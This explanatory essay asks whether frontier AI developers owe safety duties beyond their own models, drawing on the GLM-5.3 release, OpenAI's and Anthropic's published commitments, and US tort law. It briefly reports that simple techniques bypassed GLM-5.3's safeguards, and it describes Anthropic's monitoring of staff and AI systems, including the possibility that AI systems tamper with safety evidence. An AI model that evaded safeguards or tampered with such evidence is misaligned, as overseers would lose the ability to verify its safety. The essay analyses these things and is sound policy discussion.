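# Does an AI developer have a duty to make the whole industry safe, or only its own systems?

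## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most of them publish safety rules for their own models, and several also say that they want AI as a whole to turn out well. But a developer can follow its own rules and AI can still do serious damage, because a competitor's model may cause it or a customer may misuse a carefully built product. The developer has limited control over either. People inside and outside these companies therefore disagree about whether a developer is responsible only for the safety of its own models, also for what customers and governments do with them, or for the rest of the industry as well.

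Suppose Company A has trained a model that can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. It tests the model, sells access only to customers it has vetted, and adds filters that block requests from would-be attackers. A knows that Company B has an equally capable model and is about to put it on the internet for anyone to download, with no safeguards. A could warn hospitals and banks that they might now be attacked, offer B its filters, or ask a government to step in. The disagreement is about whether A has a duty to do any of these things, or may simply carry on with its own business.

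Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, so that trusted defenders could repair software first. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar strengths, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means that Z.ai publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can run and alter it.

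The real case is more complicated than the invented one. Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to finish safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also presented the release as a help to defenders, with some justification. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. So before asking what A owes, one has to settle whether B is doing anything wrong, and A is not a neutral judge of that. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that the big American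 laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge.

The two models were also not quite equal. In the results eWeek reported, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On a test of building working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

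In late 2026, the American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies, including Z.ai, follow close behind, often with open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put its lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap may be wider or narrower for other skills. But if these estimates are about right, a developer that restricts access to a dangerous cyber capability has about half a year before anyone can download an equivalent.

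### Three circles of conduct

The conduct at issue can be sorted by who engages in it. The first kind is the developer's own: how it trains and tests its models, and how its staff use them before any customer sees them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September 2026 that the laboratories' older safety frameworks (published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards) had dealt mainly with finished models and less with what happens during development. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before training runs that it expects to raise a model's abilities substantially.

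The next group is downstream deployers, meaning the businesses, public bodies and people who use someone else's model. A developer has some control over them because it writes the terms of use and, while the model runs on its own servers, can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. It gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights. In the post that Axios described, Z.ai accepted that it would not be able to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3.

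The outermost circle contains rival developers and states, and the models they build for themselves. The developer has no contract with these groups and no access to their models, and it often doesn't know what they are doing.

A state can be both a developer's customer and a power with AI plans of its own. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI says that it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think the deal leaves broad room for military use. Either way, Anthropic could decide only how the department used Claude, so what the department could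 do with AI in general depended on a competitor.

A developer has less control over the outer circles, but the danger there is not necessarily smaller, which is why most of the disagreement arises.

### Four grades of duty

What might a developer owe with respect to all this conduct? The possible answers run from modest to very demanding, and four grades are enough to tell them apart:

1. Govern one's own systems: train, test, use and supply one's own models with proper care.
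2. Do not make others' conduct worse.
3. Do a share of the work of making others safer.
4. Answer for the outcome across the industry.

In the opening case, A has already met the duty to govern its own systems. That duty extends to the organizations that deploy A's models, because a model A supplies to a hospital or an army is still A's model. How far it extends is a hard question.

If A must also avoid making others' conduct worse, it must not remove its own filters to keep pace with B, or publish a training method that B still lacks. Being ahead of competitors is a harder case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a leading company has the most power to move its competitors toward better practice, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). If speeding up rivals counts as making their conduct worse, a company could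 breach this duty merely by building the best model on the market, however carefully it did so.

Doing a share of the work of making others safer requires positive action. A might warn the makers of vulnerable software, give B its filters, pay for independent testing or argue for a law that binds them both. A share is limited, so once A has done its part, it has met its duty, even if B takes no notice.

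A company that answers for the outcome accepts no such limit. If criminals use B's model to shut down a hospital, A has also failed to some degree, whatever efforts it made beforehand. Many people will find this absurd on its face, since A does not control B and a common view in ethics is that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. A defender could reply that the duty is to persist. A must keep checking whether its efforts made any difference and change course if they did not, even after it has done everything it planned.

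The own-systems view is that a developer's duty covers only the models it builds, uses and supplies. The narrowest form of this view stops there, but most people drawn to it could also accept a ban on making other developers' AI less safe, since that too restricts only what the company itself does. The industry-wide view is that a developer also owes effort to make other developers' AI safe. Anyone who holds it accepts at least a duty to do a share, and a few may also accept responsibility for the outcome. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer must help make other developers' AI safe or only avoid making it less safe.

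Few people hold either view in pure form. Altman, for example, combined the two in his statement of September 2026. He insisted that each laboratory should work on earning public confidence without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, which sounds like the narrow view. But he also welcomed federal requirements for the whole industry and hoped that other laboratories would develop their own safety cases. A person might also accept a broad duty for one kind of danger, such as engineered diseases, and a narrow duty for everything else.

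### Harm, help and the problem of acting alone

Two ideas from economics and one from moral philosophy recur throughout the debate, and it is easy to run them together.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision or exchange that produced it. If A sells access to a customer who then attacks a hospital, the hospital bears a cost that neither A nor the customer pays. Economists usually recommend making whoever causes such a cost pay for it, through a tax, a rule or liability in court. This is a good reason for A to govern its own systems, but a much weaker reason for A to worry about B, because the damage done with B's model is B's externality. Anyone who thinks A should act on that damage anyway needs a further argument.

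That argument is likely to depend on the difference between a duty not to harm and a duty to help. A factory must keep its chemicals out of the river. If a neighbouring factory's tank leaks, the owner should raise the alarm and perhaps lend a pump, but few would say he must ruin himself to stop the leak. People ordinarily treat the duty not to harm as stricter. It holds even when it is burdensome, and we can't choose whom to spare. A duty to help demands only so much and leaves more room to choose whom to help and how. But consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results alone, see little difference in principle between poisoning a river and letting a neighbour poison it when one could have prevented it just as easily. They can therefore more readily extend a developer's duty from its own systems to the whole industry's.

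For anyone who holds that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, it matters which duty an act falls under. Governing one's own systems and not making other developers' systems less safe are both duties not to harm. Doing a share of the work of making other developers' systems safer looks like a duty to help, which is more limited. But this classification can be challenged. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. If he is right, a developer that works to make its rivals safer is repairing damage it helped to cause, and the stricter duty applies. The charge would not apply equally to every company. Amodei, for one, says that Anthropic has long argued for mandatory risk assessments.

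Amodei claims that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. By that standard, some harm is acceptable if the good outweighs it. Duties not to harm do not normally allow this kind of offsetting. Cleaning up two rivers does not entitle a factory owner to poison a third. So a developer could reduce overall risk and still break the duty not to make others' conduct worse.

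The remaining idea is the collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Suppose there are five developers, caution costs each of them 3 units of profit, and each cautious developer makes a ruinous industry-wide accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to every one of the five. A company that is cautious alone pays 3 and gets back 1, so it loses 2. If all five are cautious, each pays 3 and gets back 5, so each gains 2. But a company that cuts corners while the other four are cautious gets 4 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a company is 2 better off cutting corners, and if all five reason like this, each gains nothing instead of 2. In general, with *n* developers, a cost of caution *c* and a benefit *b* to each developer from each cautious one, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

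This sum does not include the public. The benefit outsiders get from caution is an externality, which makes caution more worthwhile for society but does not change the companies' incentives.

The problem also disappears if customers reward caution enough to bring its cost below 1 unit. Axios reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. A rule that binds all five would solve the problem too. OpenAI has publicly argued that global standards would help to "solve collective action problems", in the words of Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But such a rule might have drawbacks that the sum leaves out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving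 people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

Some people conclude from this arithmetic that a company may fairly decline to hold back alone. Others conclude that it must help create the conditions in which all companies would hold back. Both conclusions also need a moral premise, because the arithmetic alone doesn't settle what anyone owes.

### Duty, mission and strategy

A company that says it wants the whole industry to be safe may be acknowledging a duty, announcing a mission or describing a strategy. Failing in a duty is wrong, whether or not the company ever agreed to it. A mission is an aim the company chose freely, and giving it up is not wrong in itself, although a company that made promises based on its mission may owe something to people who relied on them. A strategy is a means to some end, and the company may drop it once it stops working.

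Suppose developer A gives its filters to every competitor for free, and after two years finds that none has installed them. If A gave them away as a strategy, it can sensibly stop. If it did so as part of a mission, it should look for another way to achieve the same goal. If A had a duty to do a share of the work, whether it must do more depends on whether two years of giving away filters that nobody used counts as a fair share.

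Companies rarely make clear whether they are describing a duty or a strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to cut the danger from its competitors' models as well as its own, and he calls the plan a theory of change. That describes a mission and a strategy, which is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic would wrong somebody if it did nothing about its competitors' models. Altman's remark that "every frontier lab must deliver on this" sounds much more like a duty, but the duty is for each lab to keep its own work safe.

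This ambiguity affects how people judge a change in policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, and narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might be catastrophic. It now says it will delay as needed only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anyone who saw the earlier pledge as a duty could fairly call this a breach, while those who saw it as a strategy saw a company changing its methods because its rivals were catching up.

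## What have AI companies said their safety mission covers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both started out with aims that covered all AI, whoever builds it, but their commitments are narrower. Most concern their own models. Those that concern rivals come with conditions, and the companies themselves judge whether the conditions are met.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI says it will try to build safe AGI itself but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI could therefore fulfill its mission without ever building AGI, or fail at it because a rival's AGI did great harm.

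This is a mission rather than a duty, though it sounds like the most demanding of the four grades of duty, answering for the outcome across the industry. OpenAI never accepts in the Charter that it would have wronged anyone if another developer's system turned out badly. Which grade the Charter fits depends on what OpenAI commits itself to do.

Some of these commitments include helping to make others safer. OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to driving broad adoption of that research across the AI community. It expected security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing over time, and thought this would make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, which covers uses by customers and governments.

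In a promise that goes much further, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It worries that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

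If a careful laboratory were eighteen months from AGI and OpenAI were a little further behind, OpenAI's promise would require it to drop out of the race and help that laboratory, presumably giving up much of the business that depends on competing. With one fewer competitor, the laboratory could take more time over safety. This is a large commitment, but it doesn't apply if the leading laboratory is careless, and OpenAI makes no comparable commitment for that case. The promise therefore covers the kind of rival that needs the least help with safety. OpenAI would also judge whether a laboratory was careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify.

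OpenAI also holds in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. If Amodei is right that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a company that follows this principle may add to the race that the promise to assist is supposed to end.

### What changed in OpenAI's 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, kept the mission and set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before it goes further. OpenAI would then continue its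 own work instead of stepping aside.

Altman is also more explicit about the limits of a single company. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he writes, and he wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to settle the key decisions. He says OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on the new risks, and will put significant resources from its Foundation into the effort. Someone who holds the own-systems view might instead conclude that a company with no right to decide for everybody has less reason to take charge of its rivals.

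His examples are countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and the use of AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Both would make it harder to hurt people with a rival's model, though they would not make the model itself safer. In the case of Companies A and B, this is closer to A helping the hospitals protect themselves than to A lending B its filters, but A would still be addressing dangers it did not create.

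Altman writes that OpenAI has "a responsibility" to build and deploy AI in a way that minimizes harm. On the wider world, he writes of working with others and "doing our part". People usually use that phrase for a limited share of a task, which suggests he thinks OpenAI owes only a share of the wider effort.

It is unclear how the two texts relate. In August 2026, four months after Altman published the new principles, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, which the company says there will guide it throughout the development of AGI. Altman presents his five principles as the ones that guide OpenAI's work and never mentions the Charter. The omission is awkward because he promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, yet he gives no reason for dropping the promise to assist a rival, if it has lapsed. If it is still in force, it is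 odd to leave out the most specific commitment OpenAI has made to a competitor. People can fairly ask OpenAI to honour or withdraw a promise it still publishes, but that promise is a poor guide to what the company would do if a competitor came within two years of AGI.

OpenAI's essay of November 2026 gives more reason for doubt. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner, which fits badly with a promise to withdraw in favour of one project. Altman and Brockman propose that every developer observe evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Infobae's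 *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not think laboratories alone should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

In the essay, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also pledges to forgo superintelligence if the only way to build it would take away people's control over their future. It thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same pledge. This is a strong commitment, but it covers only what OpenAI builds, so OpenAI could keep it while a rival did the opposite. OpenAI's contribution to other developers' safety is more modest. Although the figures are commercially sensitive, it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, because it hopes to base the shared thresholds partly on that measure.

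### Anthropic's founding aim and its early policy

Anthropic's founding aim was as broad as OpenAI's, to reduce risk "for everyone in the industry". Amodei says the plan was for Anthropic to develop safety techniques that others could adopt, publish analyses of risk and argue for guardrails. Its responsible practices would attract talented staff, and competitors would have to match those practices. He calls this the Race to the Top, in which a company raises its rivals' standards by example and by competing for staff, customers and reputation. These activities all belong to the third grade, doing a share of the work of making others safer.

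Amodei wrote this account in November 2026, years after the founding and in the same month that Anthropic planned to start trading its shares, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). It is an interested party's claim about its own motives. The company's early safety policy is better evidence of what it was willing to commit to, and that policy committed it to much less than the account describes.

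Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a way to manage the risks of developing increasingly capable AI. An early text of the policy states that its commitments "primarily relate to internal testing and development practices" for more powerful future versions of Claude. This is the first grade of duty, to govern one's own systems. Anthropic didn't deny that it might have a wider duty, but it didn't include one in the policy.

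Anthropic made a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help with dangerous biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

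Both of these first two versions had an escape clause tied to other developers, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. People often overlook this and describe the two versions as binding on Anthropic whatever its rivals did, and Anthropic has since done the same. The clause in version 1 was very narrow. It said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in version 2 was considerably broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. So even while the policy covered only Claude, Anthropic had accepted that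 a careless rival could change Anthropic's obligations, and that it would then have to do something about the wider problem.

Anthropic also intended these rules for its own systems to serve a broader mission by influencing the rest of the industry. In a post accompanying version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the original policy to force its own staff to take safeguards seriously. It also expected other companies to introduce similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to urge competitors and governments to act.

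### Version 3.0: plans for the company, recommendations for the industry

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company argued that risk depends on the actions of many developers, so one that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what anyone else does, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

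Critics saw this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's objection that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and must raise it only if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its existing safeguards remained in place, including the ASL-3 protections meant to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. But stronger security, meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing a model, moved into the recommendations.

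Anthropic still treats the recommendations as part of its work. It says it will advance them by setting an example, solving open technical problems and lobbying, both directly and through industry groups. Here again, it takes on part of the work of making others safer without specifying how much.

### One row of the policy

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 includes a table with columns for thresholds, the company's plans and the industry-wide recommendations. The row on automated research and development shows most clearly how far the plans and the recommendations differ.

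The threshold concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five, or if progress in AI accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two normal years. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (three times as much hardware and three times the efficiency), a year at double the rate multiplies it by about 9 × 9 = 81. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

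The company's plans at this threshold are a list of projects:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats or worrying conduct by staff and AI systems
- systematic checks on how Claude tends to behave
- internal teams that are better at getting round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
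- regular reports on all of this, which at least one independent expert reviews

In the column of recommendations, Anthropic says every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument that no users, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its product or stealing the model. The same should be true of malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The developer should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

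Anthropic could finish every project on its own list and still be unable to make these arguments. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026, ahead of schedule, it completed its goal of outdoing the participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding ways past its safeguards. This is real progress, but it is far from showing that a state-backed team would fail. Many of the plans also come from a roadmap of what Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments, so the company can revise them. In the table, the gap is smaller for weapons that people with basic technical training could make. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on these continuously, but does not guarantee it.

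Even the recommendations ask each developer to look after only its own models, so a company could follow them without policing any other. Anthropic makes broader commitments elsewhere in the policy. It will identify the most worrying routes to novel biological and chemical weapons, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. This would help against a weapon built with another company's model, and Anthropic lists it among the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do.

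Anthropic has also made a commitment about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own model adds little, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

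### Appendix A: three scenarios

The policy's appendix contains competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Two of the three scenarios depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic calls the first scenario "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if the company has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release until it has one, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead.

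"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when rivals have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed the overall level of protection these companies provide, and delay if it can't.

"General upleveling" covers individual safeguards. If strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better one, and Anthropic could adopt something as good at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

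These scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival can make a strong case for safety but the other can't. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all its competitors have strong measures. Anthropic would still have to try to copy a better safeguard from the careful rival if the cost was similar, but the other rival's weaker measures release it from any obligation to wait. A lack of information has much the same effect, because both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough.

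Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1, after readers raised the point, that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company has since chosen to delay its new models by six weeks, and that Amodei plans to review the delay in January and will extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress.

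Although the appendix concerns competitors, every obligation in it is about Anthropic's own models. The level of care Anthropic has promised depends on what rivals do, but the appendix does not require Anthropic to make rivals more careful. At most, it gives rivals a reason to demonstrate their own safety openly, since they can then hold Anthropic to the same standard.

### The threshold in November 2026

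Anthropic has now had to apply part of this. On 10 November 2026, before its stock market listing, it announced in a filing to the American securities regulator that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the wording through three drafts. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. By 10 November it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on anything it had observed in current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

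Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

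Meeting the threshold makes Anthropic's own list of projects apply, but it doesn't follow that the company must now delay anything. To trigger "Anthropic in the lead", it would also need a highly capable model, already built or imminent, and clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Anthropic says that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. Evidence that rivals are far behind may also be hard to find. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim of "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. When Zinner wrote, Anthropic's policy page listed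 nothing newer than the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force.

### How the statements compare

Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting similar safety frameworks by March 2026, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of the first RSP. A company that publishes such a framework accepts a duty to govern its own systems, but takes on a broader duty only if it says something explicit about other developers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all backed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown, but such general support doesn't commit a company to helping others slow down.

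The table places the main statements from OpenAI and Anthropic on the four grades of duty.

| Statement | What the company undertakes | Main limit | Grade of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Spread safety research; stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | No comparable promise if the leading project is careless | A share of making others safer, within an industry-wide mission |
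| Altman, principles (April 2026) | Minimize harm from OpenAI's products; work with others to make society more resilient | No assist promise; no set amount of help | Govern its own systems, plus a share |
| OpenAI, essay (November 2026) | Never build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control; publish perplexity figures | The pledge binds only OpenAI | Govern its own systems, plus a small share |
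| Amodei, on Anthropic's founding aim | Reduce risk across the industry through example, shared techniques and advocacy | An aim recalled years later | A share, described as a strategy |
| Anthropic, RSP versions 1 to 2.2 (2023–2025) | Do not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Escape clause if rivals lack equivalent safeguards | Govern its own systems |
| Anthropic, RSP version 3.4, company plans and recommendations (July 2026) | Carry out its own safety projects; promote stricter standards for all | Will not follow the stricter standards unconditionally | Govern its own systems, plus a share |
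| Anthropic, RSP version 3.4, Appendix A (July 2026) | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it falls short | One careless rival can remove the promise to delay | Govern its own systems, to a standard that depends on rivals |

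## What does the law require of a developer when others cause the harm?

A company can't rewrite its legal duties when rivals catch up, as it can its own promises. In the United States, many of these duties come from tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that negligence, or failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts may also decide that AI models are products, which would bring in stricter rules about defects, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

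A developer owes reasonable care to everyone whom its own activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare explains. Its duty is less clear when someone else chooses to cause the harm.

### The general rule

American courts start from the rule that nobody has to control what other people do. Section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, states that there is no duty to stop a third person from physically harming someone unless a special relation exists (quoted by the Arizona Court of Appeals, 1989). In general, there is also no duty to warn the people in danger.

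The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them. The US Olympic Committee knew that coaches in Olympic sports were abusing athletes, and it had required each sport's governing body to adopt safety policies. But the appeal court found that this did not enable it to control this coach, according to Kennedys' *The duty to protect from third party harm*. The claim against the committee therefore failed. The claim against USA Taekwondo survived because that body registered coaches and could keep him out of competitions. The Supreme Court upheld both results, according to Justia's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*. It also held that courts cannot use general policy factors, such as how foreseeable the harm was, to create a duty where none otherwise exists.

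A developer that knows a rival is careless and has published advice on how to be careful is in much the same position as the Olympic Committee, while one that can shut off a dangerous customer's account looks more like USA Taekwondo.

### When a customer misuses the model

A developer cannot rely entirely on the general rule when a customer does the harm, because supplying the model was the developer's own act. Ramakrishnan says it is unclear how much liability should follow. He considers it indefensible to impose none, as some people in the industry appear to think the law should, but he also rejects liability for every misuse. For example, he finds it implausible that a developer should have to pay just because it released a model that taught a beginner to program well enough to steal cryptocurrency. Courts have been similarly reluctant to make ordinary sellers screen their customers, and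 have ruled that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence.

However, under the rule on negligent entrustment, someone who hands over a dangerous thing can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to misuse it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can cover carelessly entrusting someone with a highly dangerous model, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself. If Company A sold its hacking model to a buyer who had asked how to hold a hospital to ransom, A would face a serious risk of liability. The vetting A does in the opening case is therefore a sensible legal precaution as well as a moral one.

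Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic Liability*. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable when others use their systems to cause harm. This is a proposal, not current law, although Ramakrishnan agrees that negligence can cover a failure to protect a model from theft.

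A special relationship can create a duty even after the sale. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which a psychiatric outpatient told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Twenty-nine states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

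Plaintiffs are now trying to establish a similar duty for AI companies. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. It did not tell the police because it thought the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in which nine people died, including the shooter. Families are suing in US federal court for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, according to Newsday (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September.

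The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but that its global affairs team overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in*, 2026). OpenAI says it learned only after the shooting that the user had opened a second account. If the plaintiffs can prove their allegations, the company had the kind of specific warning the therapists had in *Tarasoff*, though perhaps not an identifiable victim.

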